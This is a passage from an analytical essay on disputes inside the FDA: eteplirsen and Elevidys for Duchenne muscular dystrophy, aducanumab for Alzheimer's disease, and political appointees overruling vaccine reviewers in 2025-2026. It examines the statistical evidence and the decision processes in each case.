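Unger had the stronger argument because the sponsor bears the burden of proof before approval. The threshold was unknown, so Sarepta could not show that its drug had reached it. Woodcock treated the same lack of knowledge as a reason for flexibility.

They also disagreed about the 12-boy trial. Woodcock compared each boy's dystrophin at week 180 with his loss of points on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a 34-point scale of abilities such as standing and climbing. For the nine boys who could still walk and had a biopsy, the figures in her memo give a correlation of −0.80, meaning that boys with more dystrophin tended to have lost fewer points. Without the boy who had the most dystrophin, the correlation weakens to −0.62.

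Unger found that that boy's scores swung by four or five points between tests. He then fitted a line through all of each boy's scores and got an R² of 0.36, which he described as no correlation. He overstated this, since an R² of 0.36 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. But with only nine boys, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Woodcock had also found no strong correlation with walking distance, so her result came from the more favorable of two measures.

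More broadly, she told the advisory committee that the FDA tries hard to avoid approving useless drugs but thinks too little about rejecting useful ones, an error that hurts patients with devastating diseases most. Eteplirsen had seemed fairly safe, and the boys could not wait.

However, Unger proposed a way to give boys eteplirsen without approving it. Sarepta could compare higher and lower doses in a randomized trial, while other boys got the drug through an expanded access program that charged only enough to recover its costs. Reviewers suspected that the dose was much too low, and Woodcock herself wanted Sarepta to explore higher ones. Unger also warned that weekly infusions through implanted catheters would cause infections, and that families might stop steroids, which do slow the disease, in favor of what he called "a scientifically elegant placebo".

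Many experts sided with Woodcock. Miceli and Nelson, two Duchenne researchers who had written to the FDA with 33 colleagues, supported accelerated approval and said the agency's briefing documents contained errors and questionable comparisons. In April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the 12-boy trial had not provided substantial evidence of effectiveness, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The six votes in favor included the consumer representative and both patient representatives.

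### A director involved from the start

Woodcock was involved with eteplirsen before the dispute reached her. Unger counted 15 meetings at which staff briefed or joined her on the drug, eight of them before Sarepta applied for approval. She also brought reviewers to meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer described as "intense," "personal," and "intimidating." Unger received 2,792 e-mails urging approval, and some of the messages to staff were abusive.

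*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a report by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, gives the fullest account of Woodcock's role. According to the report, Woodcock acknowledged that she had been leaning toward approval as early as 2014 and had tried to win the reviewers over. On May 4, 2016, before she had seen their draft reviews, she told them she had reached a different conclusion from theirs. John Jenkins and Robert Temple, two of the managers who had resisted Graham's and Mosholder's conclusions, joined Unger in urging her to wait for Study 301.

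On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to grant approval within four business days if the new data showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The results arrived on June 27 and disappointed her, so the FDA did not approve the drug right away. But on July 6 she told the reviewers she still favored approval. She circulated a draft of her decision on July 11 and made it final on July 14.

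By then the reviewers had largely stopped arguing. One of them, who spoke to Borio's board on condition of anonymity, knew the research on dystrophin levels well and thought parts of Woodcock's reasoning were new, but did not send comments because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. The board feared that Woodcock's conduct "could have chilled scientific debate". Unger complained that she had decided too early but conceded that there had been "adequate time and place for the discussion of various views".

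The board's concern was reasonable, because reviewers who know the director's answer have less reason to look for evidence against it, and a lack of comments on the final draft may then look like agreement. A center director is entitled to disagree with reviewers, and early meetings can help a sponsor avoid a bad trial, but Woodcock could have asked for written reviews before giving her own opinion.

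She also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". She thought the company could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs without approval. She noted that its share price had fallen after the advisory committee meeting and risen after her June letter. Sarepta had told the FDA that it faced "dire financial constraints" and had asked for written assurance that good data would bring approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

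Woodcock's concern about the company's finances had a public purpose, because a bankrupt company cannot finish a trial. Under Unger's proposal for expanded access, the company could have charged only enough to recover its costs, which would not have financed much new research. That helps explain why the proposal would not have satisfied her. But a sponsor's need for money does not make its drug more likely to work, and if the FDA counts that need in a drug's favor, companies have less reason to pay for a convincing trial before they apply. In her decision memo, Woodcock based the approval on the dystrophin results and the needs of patients, and did not mention the company's finances.

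### An appeal that could not decide the science

Woodcock signed her decision on July 14. On July 16 Unger finished his own memo, which recommended a complete response letter, and on July 18 he appealed to the commissioner's office.

CDER's ombudsman, Virginia Behr, doubted that a review panel made sense when the center director was a party to the dispute and would also have the final word. She also warned that a panel could take another 50 business days. Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip it. Their decision was understandable, but a panel's written opinion would have given the commissioner an independent view of the science.

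The appeal board, chaired by Borio, reported on August 8 that Unger had been able to present his views and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It did not recommend sending the case back to her. But it noted that only Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific arguments, and it urged Commissioner Robert Califf, then serving under President Obama, to review them himself or have a panel of experts do so. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support accelerated approval.

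Califf did not take up either suggestion and sided with Woodcock. In his September 16 memo, quoted by Lincoln Daily News, he wrote that he would "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority to make the decision". He said he had no more technical expertise than those already involved. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reports that he also thought it would be inappropriate for him, as a political appointee, to alter the decision. The FDA announced the approval on September 19.

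The case for keeping appointees out of such decisions is strong, especially after the overrides of 2025 and 2026. But Califf could not have settled this dispute by deferring to career staff, because Unger and Borio were career officials too. With an expert panel, he could have answered the scientific question without imposing his own opinion.

Before finishing his memo, Califf sent a draft to the people involved and asked for factual corrections. Unger pointed out a problem he had noticed only while writing his final review. Sarepta's original staining had shown 13% positive fibers before treatment, while the new method showed 1.1%. Samples from three boys had been tested with both methods, and the results differed by a factor of ten. Unger wrote that Woodcock had not known this when she signed her memo. But she had explained in that memo why she did not think the two methods were comparable,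 and Unger had told the board that his charts would probably not have changed her mind.

Borio objected that Califf's draft omitted the 0.3% increase. She did not think the lack of an established threshold was enough to justify treating any increase as sufficient. In his final memo, Califf acknowledged the dispute over the amount. BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction* reported that he also wanted the authors or the journal to correct or retract the 2013 paper.

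The FDA published Woodcock's memo, Unger's appeal and Borio's report, so outsiders could judge the arguments. Ronald Farkas, who had led the review team, left the agency. The anonymous reviewer told the board that at least two colleagues had left or were leaving after the internal dispute and outside pressure. In November Califf said the people involved were still working together and were "not adversaries", according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*.

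### What later trials found

Unger had warned that the approval would set a precedent, while Califf called the case unique. The next test was golodirsen, a Sarepta drug that works the same way on exon 53 and raised dystrophin from about 0.1% to 1% of normal. In August 2019 Unger refused to approve it, citing the risk of infections from infusion ports and kidney damage in animals. Sarepta appealed to Peter Stein, who had succeeded Jenkins as director of the Office of New Drugs. Stein ruled for the company, and the FDA granted accelerated approval that December. Sarepta got a new decision on the merits because Stein had not made the first one, whereas Unger had no such official to turn to in 2016.

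The FDA approved a third Sarepta drug, casimersen, in 2021, again because it raised dystrophin. These approvals support Unger's prediction, although each drug raised dystrophin more than eteplirsen had.

Sarepta tested golodirsen and casimersen together in a confirmatory trial called ESSENCE. Sarepta (2025) announced the results in November 2025, nearly nine years after the trial began. It had randomly assigned 225 boys aged 6 to 13 to one of the drugs or a placebo. According to NeurologyLive (2026), after 96 weeks the treated boys climbed four steps 0.06 steps per second faster than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.309). Estimated from these figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.18, so the trial does not exclude a modest benefit. The main secondary measures of function showed no significant benefit either.

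Sarepta also emphasized an analysis that excluded patients whose treatment the COVID-19 pandemic had affected, and argued that the results were clinically meaningful, as Muscular Dystrophy News' *DMD drugs show promise despite trial's missing main goal* reported. Such an analysis can be a reason to run a new trial, but not to count a failed one as a success. The company has still asked for full approval of both drugs, citing data from ordinary medical practice as further support. The FDA is due to decide by February 28, 2027, and could withdraw the drugs if it refuses, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*.

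ESSENCE counts against Woodcock's reasoning. If drugs that raise dystrophin by almost one percentage point do not clearly help, an increase of a third of a point is a poor predictor of benefit. But the trial did not test eteplirsen, which treats boys with different mutations.

The FDA had required Sarepta to run a further trial of eteplirsen. That trial, MIS51ON, compared the approved weekly dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram with doses of 100 and 200, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*. A trial record on DataLookout lists September 7, 2026, as the date of the last measurements for the trial's main outcome, almost ten years after the approval.

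Woodcock had pointed to another study, Study 301, as confirmation. It was comparing treated boys with untreated boys who had other mutations. Her own memo reveals the weakness of this design. If some mutations let boys walk two years longer without any drug, a difference between the groups might come from the mutations rather than the drug. Unger's gloomiest forecast, that eteplirsen would stay on the market indefinitely whether or not anyone confirmed its benefit, has so far been right.

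### Marks and the gene therapy

Elevidys raised a different scientific question, which was whether a protein designed by scientists would work in place of dystrophin. The treatment is a single infusion of a virus that carries a gene into muscle cells. The full dystrophin gene does not fit into the virus, so scientists designed a much shorter version, which makes a protein called micro-dystrophin. Early studies found plenty of it, at tens of percent of the normal dystrophin level. But nobody is born with micro-dystrophin, so reviewers could not judge whether it worked by looking at patients with Becker muscular dystrophy.

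In an early trial, Sarepta gave 41 boys aged four to seven either Elevidys or a placebo. After 48 weeks, the groups' North Star scores did not differ significantly. The four- and five-year-olds did about 2.5 points better on Elevidys than on placebo, but the older boys did slightly worse. The older treated boys had started weaker than those on placebo, which could explain their result. Dividing a small trial by age can also produce such a difference by chance.

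In May 2023 an advisory committee voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval of Elevidys. The review team still recommended against it, but in June Peter Marks, the center director, approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. He relied on the level of micro-dystrophin and the better results in that age group. Sarepta had already treated the patients in EMBARK, a larger trial, and expected results before the end of the year. Boys with Duchenne can permanently lose muscle during a delay, but waiting a few months would have let the FDA decide with much better evidence.

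Sarepta announced the EMBARK results that October. The trial had randomly assigned 125 boys aged four to seven to Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group on the North Star scale (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 1.74; p = 0.24), so the trial failed on its main measure. But the treated boys stood up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the placebo group (p = 0.0025) and covered ten meters 0.42 seconds faster (p = 0.0048).

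In June 2024 Marks gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The reviewers had recommended against this, as had Nicole Verdun, who ran CBER's office for gene therapies, and Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who ran its clinical evaluation office.

The dissenters objected on statistical grounds that researchers should treat secondary results as exploratory when the main one fails, because otherwise a company could measure many things and choose the best. Marks could answer that the two p-values were very low. Both would have stayed below 0.05 even if Sarepta had run ten such tests and multiplied each p-value by ten, which is a strict correction. His case for boys who could walk was therefore stronger than Woodcock's for eteplirsen. The remaining doubts were whether half a second mattered to the boys, and whether side effects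 such as vomiting had revealed who got the gene therapy and influenced how hard the boys tried.

Marks had much less evidence for patients who could not walk. EMBARK had included none of them, and a faster time to stand up means little for a teenager in a wheelchair. He inferred a benefit from their micro-dystrophin levels and from the results in younger boys. This inference was the weakest part of his decision, because older patients have already lost much of the muscle that the protein is meant to protect.

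### The deaths of 2025

In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In June it reported that a 15-year-old had died the same way. Neither boy had been able to walk, and Sarepta stopped shipments for such patients. In July the FDA learned that a man with another form of muscular dystrophy had also died of liver failure, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. The agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first and then agreed, but within about a week the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. That November the agency added a boxed warning about liver failure and limited the approved use to patients who could walk.

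Marks was no longer at the FDA. The administration had forced him out that spring after a conflict over vaccines.

The reviewers' main objection had been that Sarepta had not shown a benefit, and the deaths do not prove them right, because a treatment can work and still kill some patients. Nor was liver damage a complete surprise, since the 2023 label already warned of serious liver injury. But doctors have to weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits. They might accept a small risk of death from a therapy that reliably kept teenagers breathing on their own. Both boys, however, belonged to the group that Marks had added in 2024, patients who could not walk, and for that group the evidence of benefit was little more than a protein level.

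Sarepta is now trying to make Elevidys safer for older patients. In April 2026 it began treating a group who also receive sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to see whether this reduces liver injury (Sarepta, 2026). Sales of Elevidys have fallen. The company has chosen a new chief executive to help it recover (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

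## Aducanumab: medical and statistical reviews that reached opposite conclusions

In the disputes over eteplirsen and Elevidys, a center director overruled the review team. With aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, the FDA's reviewers disagreed among themselves. Looking at the same two trials, the medical reviewers thought Biogen had shown that the drug slowed the disease, and the statisticians thought it had not.

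### Studies 301 and 302

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears the plaques of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, to test whether the drug also slowed patients' decline. The company enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's and assigned each to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months.

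The main outcome was a score on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale on which higher scores are worse. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, including memory and personal care (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*).

The drug can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, known as ARIA, especially in people with a gene variant called APOE ε4. Biogen therefore initially limited carriers of the variant in the high-dose groups to 6 milligrams per kilogram. In 2017 it raised their dose to 10, the same as other patients in those groups. By then, Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients than Study 302 had. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 22% of patients in Study 301 reached full dosing, compared with 29% in Study 302.

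Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis of about half the patients predicted that the trials would fail. The analysis assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both trials, so poor results in Study 301 lowered the predicted chance of success in Study 302. But Biogen had kept collecting data until the trials stopped, and with those data included, the high dose in Study 302 met the trial's goal.

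*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023) reports these results in points on the CDR-SB. Negative differences favor the drug.

| | Study 302 | Study 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Low dose minus placebo | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| High dose minus placebo | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval for the high dose | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.33 |

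The interval for Study 302 was calculated from its p-value of 0.012. The interval for Study 301 assumes the same precision, since the trials were about the same size.

High-dose patients in Study 302 worsened 22% less than those on placebo, while high-dose patients in Study 301 did no better than placebo. The simple average of the two differences is −0.18 points, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.04, so together the trials do not show a benefit on the main measure. The trials do not flatly contradict each other, because even if the drug worked equally well in both, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.42 points about one time in 18.

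### A year of joint analysis

In June 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers, agreed with Biogen to analyze the data together. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges over the next year. Biogen kept the records of the working meetings.

FDA statisticians helped with the first task, deciding whether stopping early had made the data useless, but were largely absent from the second, working out why Study 301 had failed. According to an internal FDA review from May 2021, published in the same committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, said the neurology staff had told his team it was no longer needed and had stopped inviting it to the working meetings.

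In September 2019, Massie told other FDA statisticians at an internal seminar that the evidence was insufficient. The neurology reviewers did not attend. A month later, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed toward full approval.

The joint team had started with five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work, so the outcome was not fixed in advance. But after the first stage, it focused much more on why one trial had failed than on whether the other had succeeded by chance. The same kind of one-sided search weakened Marciniak's rereading of RECORD, though in this case it favored the sponsor. The reviewers who had helped develop the explanation for the failed trial then had to judge it.

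Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, proposed that the FDA assign different staff to review an application after collaborations like the one with Biogen. That would make the review more independent, but it would exclude the staff who knew the data best.

### How each side read the trials

Kevin Krudys, who presented the medical reviewers' case, pointed out that the high dose in Study 302 had slowed decline on all four measures. The effect ranged from 18% on a short memory test to 40% on a scale of everyday activities. The low dose had done about equally well in both trials, so only the high-dose group in Study 301 was inconsistent with the other results.

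The medical reviewers attributed Study 301's weaker result to fewer full doses and to a few patients who declined unusually fast. In Study 301, patients who received more than eight uninterrupted full doses did about as well as similar patients in Study 302. A small earlier trial, Study 103, also suggested that higher doses cleared more amyloid and slowed decline more.

The statisticians did not think dosing could explain the difference. Patients without the gene variant had been eligible for the full dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. After the 2017 change, the low dose in Study 302 did better than the high dose. Leaving out three of the four fast decliners in Study 301 did not change its result. Comparing only patients who had received many uninterrupted doses undid the randomization, because people who tolerate a drug well may differ from those who do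 not.

Massie also had doubts about Study 302 itself. He thought its placebo group might have worsened by chance, worried that more than 40% of the final scores were missing, and argued that ARIA could have revealed who was taking the drug.

Chance is a possible but weak explanation for Study 302's favorable high-dose result. If the drug did nothing, at least one of the two trials would produce a result that favorable only about 1.2% of the time. That figure accounts for choosing the better trial afterward, which Alexander and colleagues criticized, as NeurologyLive reported. The medical reviewers therefore had a real signal. But the FDA normally requires two successful trials, or one plus confirmatory evidence, and the reviewers were asking it to accept one successful trial alongside an equally large failed one.

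### Did the statisticians make errors?

Dickson and colleagues work for Pentara Corporation, a statistics consultancy, and had written to the FDA and its committee about the drug. They used only public documents and concluded that the statistical review was wrong on most key points.

Dickson and colleagues' best point concerns the order of the tests. Biogen had set an order for testing the doses and outcomes to guard against chance findings. According to the statistical review, testing in Study 302 had to stop when the low dose failed on the CDR-SB (p = 0.09), which would disqualify the high dose's results on the other three measures. Dickson and colleagues say that the protocol allowed testing of the high dose to continue regardless, and that the FDA had agreed to this in advance. If they describe the protocol correctly, the statisticians were wrong and all three results count. However,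 the first of the three passed only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0493, and anything above 0.05 would have ended the testing there.

They are also mostly right about missing data, because the main result stayed significant when Biogen made less favorable assumptions about the patients without final scores.

Dickson and colleagues only partly answer Massie's point that one placebo group might have done worse than the other by chance. They note that placebo patients in both trials declined by less than the 2.0 points Biogen had expected, but this doesn't address the difference between the two groups. If placebo patients in Study 302 had worsened by 1.56 points, as in Study 301, the high dose's advantage would have been 0.21 instead of 0.39, and chance could explain it. However, they also show that the placebo group in Study 302 did slightly better than its counterpart on the short memory test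 and about the same on a longer one, so a placebo group that did worse by chance cannot easily explain the whole pattern.

The possibility that ARIA unblinded the trials is harder to dismiss. ARIA occurred in 41.3% of patients on 10 milligrams per kilogram, according to *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease*, compared with 10.3% of those on placebo in Study 302. Dickson and colleagues reply that separate raters who did not know about the ARIA scored the patients. When Biogen excluded every score recorded after ARIA, the high dose's advantage grew to 0.57 points.

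That is evidence against a large bias, but the raters relied on reports from patients and their companions, who might have guessed the treatment. The exclusion also removed 127 of 299 final scores in the high-dose group but only 34 of 288 in the placebo group, so the two groups could no longer be compared fairly.

The statisticians had found little correlation in individual patients between losing amyloid and declining more slowly. Dickson and colleagues answer that individual scores are noisy and groups are more informative. Across nine treatment groups in three trials, those that lost more amyloid declined more slowly, except for the high-dose group in Study 301. But the dispute is about that group, so setting it aside as an outlier assumes what the medical reviewers needed to show.

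Finally, Dickson and colleagues combined all four measures into one test:

Z = average z-score / √((1 + ρ(k − 1))/k)

*k* is the number of measures and ρ is the average correlation between them. The more correlated the measures are, the more they repeat one another and the weaker the combined evidence is. The average z-score in Study 302 was about 2.62. With their assumed correlation of 0.3, Z is 3.81 and the p-value is about 0.0001. They also cite earlier studies with correlations of about 0.5, which would give a Z of 3.32 and a p-value of about 0.0009.

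That is still strong evidence, and their combined result for both trials also favored the drug (p = 0.0003). But they chose this test after seeing the results. The FDA's statisticians had already objected to similar calculations by Biogen and the agency's pharmacologists, because adding measures afterward can exaggerate the evidence.

Dickson and colleagues also criticize the medical review for claiming that Study 301 did not meaningfully weaken the evidence from Study 302. They think the proposed explanations account for less than half of the gap between the two trials' results, perhaps a third. This concession matters more than the error about the testing order, because the unexplained failure of Study 301 was central to the statisticians' dissent. The statisticians were entitled to ask for another trial even if several of their criticisms of Study 302 were wrong.

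### The shared briefing document

For the advisory committee meeting on November 6, 2020, the neurology office and Biogen wrote a single briefing document together. Only CDER's cancer office had done this before, for drugs on which there was broad agreement. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted for its own response and move it to the company's section.

The statisticians learned of the joint document when they received a draft two or three days before comments were due. They insisted on including their own review, which became the second appendix, starting on page 246.

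The FDA published the document on November 4. Biogen's shares rose 44%, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*. The rise suggests that investors gave the opening more weight than the appendix. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* notes that the agency also posted a narrated slide presentation by Massie.

Unlike the February 2004 committee on antidepressants, this committee therefore had the full dissent, and its members relied on it heavily. According to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, they called the FDA's analysis "terrifically one-sided". They voted 8 to 1, with two uncertain, that Study 302 was not strong evidence on its own. Ten voted against treating it as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of all the data, and one was uncertain.

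Dickson and colleagues say mistakes in the statistical review influenced these votes. However, Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, told the committee's chair that the last vote was largely due to the conflict between the two trials. The trials conflicted regardless of which order of the tests was correct.

### Approval on amyloid

Dunn's office continued to consider full approval. In March and April 2021 it took the case to CDER's council of senior staff. Most members thought the evidence was insufficient and recommended a third trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss whether it would suit aducanumab.

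On April 26 the staff proposed accelerated approval to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of CDER. She supported it, as did Peter Marks, who would later overrule his reviewers on Elevidys. Sylva Collins, who led the Office of Biostatistics, said the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. The FDA granted accelerated approval on June 7, on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

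At the November meeting, Dunn had said that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency had also written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such an effect would predict a benefit. FDA officials later told the House committees that newer data on two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had contributed to the change.

New data are a good reason to reconsider, but also to consult the committee again, especially because the high dose in Study 301 had cleared amyloid without slowing decline on the main measure. The FDA did not consult it again, and three committee members resigned in protest.

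Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reported that after the approval, the FDA released the statistical review again with its other review documents. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported that the release also revealed Collins's opposition. The council's minutes and the internal review became public only in December 2022, when the House committees published them.

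### The investigations and the end of sales

The House committees concluded that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, kept incomplete records and used a joint briefing document when it should not have. The FDA's internal review had already conceded the last point, but it defended the collaboration on the grounds that patients had so few treatments. The review also found that staff had not taken the dispute as far up the management chain as Equal Voice required. The director of the Office of New Drugs first heard of the dispute at about the time the advisory committee's documents were due.

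*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 24 accelerated approvals, ten of them chosen because people had raised concerns. The inspector general singled out aducanumab, eteplirsen and a drug for preventing preterm birth that the FDA withdrew in 2023. Aducanumab's administrative file documented five meetings with Biogen during the year of joint analysis, whereas the House committees had found more than 40. The inspector general also noted that the statisticians' disagreement had remained informal, so nobody outside the chain of command had to rule on it.

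The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new accelerated approval council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The inspector general closed a second recommendation, on documenting meetings with sponsors, as implemented.

Aducanumab sold poorly. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year and earned $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, and said the decision was not related to safety or effectiveness (Biogen, 2024).

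By then lecanemab had received full approval after a successful confirmatory trial, and donanemab received it later in 2024. Their success makes it more plausible that clearing amyloid helps patients, so Dunn's reasoning has better support than it had in 2021. But their success does not explain why Study 301 failed, and Biogen ended the trial that could have shown whether aducanumab itself worked.

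## Vaccines and teplizumab: appointed leaders who overruled career reviewers, 2025–2026

Career officials approved eteplirsen, Elevidys and aducanumab over the objections of colleagues who wanted better evidence. When the FDA's appointed leaders overruled career reviewers in 2025 and 2026, they mostly restricted or blocked products the reviewers wanted to approve. Procedures that help reviewers only when they want a stricter decision would not help a reviewer whose superiors blocked a good product for bad reasons.

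### Prasad's override memos

Novavax applied in April 2024 to sell its COVID-19 vaccine, Nuvaxovid, for everyone aged 12 and over. On April 1, 2025, the target date for a decision, the review committee recommended approval, according to the *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* by its chair (Wolfgang, 2025). KEYT reported that about 30 FDA scientists made the recommendation.

The FDA did not send the approval. CBER's interim director and another official, whose title the agency redacted, asked staff that day to pause it, according to FDA's *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2025). BioSpace's *FDA Grants Narrow Approval of Novavax’s COVID Shot as Makary Teases Changes* cites a Politico report that Sara Brenner, then a deputy commissioner, intervened directly in the review. In May, Vinay Prasad, an academic cancer specialist who had criticized booster shots for healthy people,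 took over CBER. On May 16, the FDA approved Nuvaxovid only for people aged 65 and over and people aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk.

Prasad then narrowed the approvals of two Moderna vaccines against the reviewers' advice. He limited the approval of mNEXSPIKE on May 30 and, in a July 9 memo, limited the approval of Spikevax for children aged six months to 11 years, as BioSpace's *Vinay Prasad Overruled Reviewers on Moderna’s COVID-19 Shot for Kids* reported.

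Prasad explained the May decisions in two memos, *Center Director Decisional Memo* on Nuvaxovid and *Center Director Override Memo* on mNEXSPIKE (Prasad, 2025). The large placebo-controlled trials of COVID-19 vaccines dated from 2020 and 2021. Since then, the FDA had judged updated vaccines by antibody levels and observational studies. Nobody knew how much protection a given rise in antibodies brought. People who choose to get another dose also tend to look after their health, which makes a vaccine look more effective in observational studies than it is.

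Meanwhile, COVID-19 had become less deadly. Prasad cited a Danish estimate that by 2022 it killed fewer than 7 in 100,000 infected adults under 73 who had no other illness. He argued that with the risk of death this low, even rare side effects such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, might outweigh the vaccines' benefit.

His case on mNEXSPIKE was stronger in one respect. Moderna had shown that it worked about as well as the company's older vaccine, but nobody had recently tested the older one against a placebo. The noninferiority trials of Ketek had the same weakness. The largest trial had also given mNEXSPIKE to only 5,706 people. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would not appear in a group that size more than half the time.

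The reviewers thought the benefits still outweighed the risks for everyone aged 12 and over. *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals against the advice of agency*, in the Marshall Independent, reports that they cited a study of 30,000 adults for Nuvaxovid. It also gives an official estimate of 32,000 to 51,000 US deaths from COVID-19 since the previous fall. That estimate is a good argument for vaccinating people at high risk, whom Prasad had included, but a weaker one for vaccinating healthy 30-year-olds.

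Both companies agreed to run placebo-controlled trials in people aged 50 to 64 without high-risk conditions. These trials can show whether the vaccines still prevent illness, but showing whether they save lives in this group would require an unrealistically large trial. At a death rate of 7 per 100,000, a trial would need about 670,000 infected people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a vaccine that halved that rate. Novavax's final report is due in January 2027.

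### What outsiders could check

The FDA published Prasad's memos along with the staff's reviews, so outsiders could compare them. In both May memos, he praised the reviewers' "commendable job" and disagreed with "certain aspects of their conclusions", but did not identify a mistake in their analysis. Jeremy Faust, a Harvard physician and frequent critic of the administration, made a similar complaint about the Spikevax memo, according to NTD's *Top FDA Vaccine Official Overruled Reviewers 3 Times on COVID-19 Shots*.

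In the Nuvaxovid memo, Prasad wrote that some analyses suggested "net harm" from continuing to vaccinate people at low risk, and cited two papers in footnotes. Tracy Beth Høeg, then special assistant to Commissioner Marty Makary, co-wrote both, and Prasad and Makary co-wrote one of them with her. The other paper's title names Pfizer's mRNA vaccine, whereas Nuvaxovid is a protein vaccine.

Two weeks later, Prasad used nearly the same sentence in a memo about mNEXSPIKE, with the same footnote numbers, 24 and 25. Both footnotes in that memo cite an article in which he and Makary had announced their vaccine policy, so he had probably copied the sentence without updating the notes. The evidence for net harm came largely from the people who were making the policy, though officials may cite their own work, and a wrong footnote does not make a claim false.

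Prasad also quoted former commissioner Robert Califf's support for placebo-controlled trials of boosters in low-risk people, though Prasad said this had not affected his decision. Califf had called such trials reasonable, which is different from refusing approval until they are finished.

A health department spokesperson told CBS News that it was "a distortion of the facts" to say that Prasad had overruled FDA scientists. That denial is hard to reconcile with a document that Prasad had called an "override memo".

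The appointees have a better defense. How much proof a vaccine needs before healthy people receive it is partly a policy judgment, and voters can hold a president's appointees responsible for policy more easily than they can a review committee. Center directors had also intervened before. Makary often pointed out that Prasad's predecessor, Peter Marks, had approved COVID-19 boosters over the doubts of two senior career officials, who then left. If Unger was right to demand more proof from Sarepta, Prasad was not wrong merely because he demanded more from Novavax.

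But a stricter standard is fairer if sponsors know about it before they run their trials. Prasad and Makary published their policy on May 20, four days after the Nuvaxovid decision and more than a year after Novavax had applied. The reviewers had concluded that the data met the legal requirements for approval in everyone aged 12 and over. A leader who overrules that conclusion should explain why it is wrong, but Prasad did so only in general terms.

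Prasad's later instructions to staff were less open to scrutiny. In an e-mail of November 28, 2025, published by BioCentury, he asserted without providing data that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children, and he used the claim to support requiring randomized trials before approval for most vaccines. BioSpace's *Experts Decry Prasad Memo's Lack of Transparency as Vaccine Stocks Dip* reports that he said he welcomed dissent but expected staff to keep it behind closed doors, and that he offered resignation as an option for those who would not.

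### The flu vaccine that Prasad declined to review

On February 3, 2026, Prasad signed a refusal-to-file letter for Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which meant the FDA would not begin a review. According to Moderna (2026), the only reason he gave was that the company had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose flu vaccine. The trial included more than 40,000 people aged 50 and over. US health officials recommend a high-dose vaccine for people aged 65 and over.

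The objection had some merit. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 older people catch flu after a standard dose and 15 after a high dose. A new vaccine that also lets 15 people catch flu would lead to 25% fewer cases than the standard dose, but it would be no better than the high dose, which older people should already be getting. CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application for new mRNA flu* reports that a senior FDA official accused Moderna of choosing a weak comparison to make its product look good.

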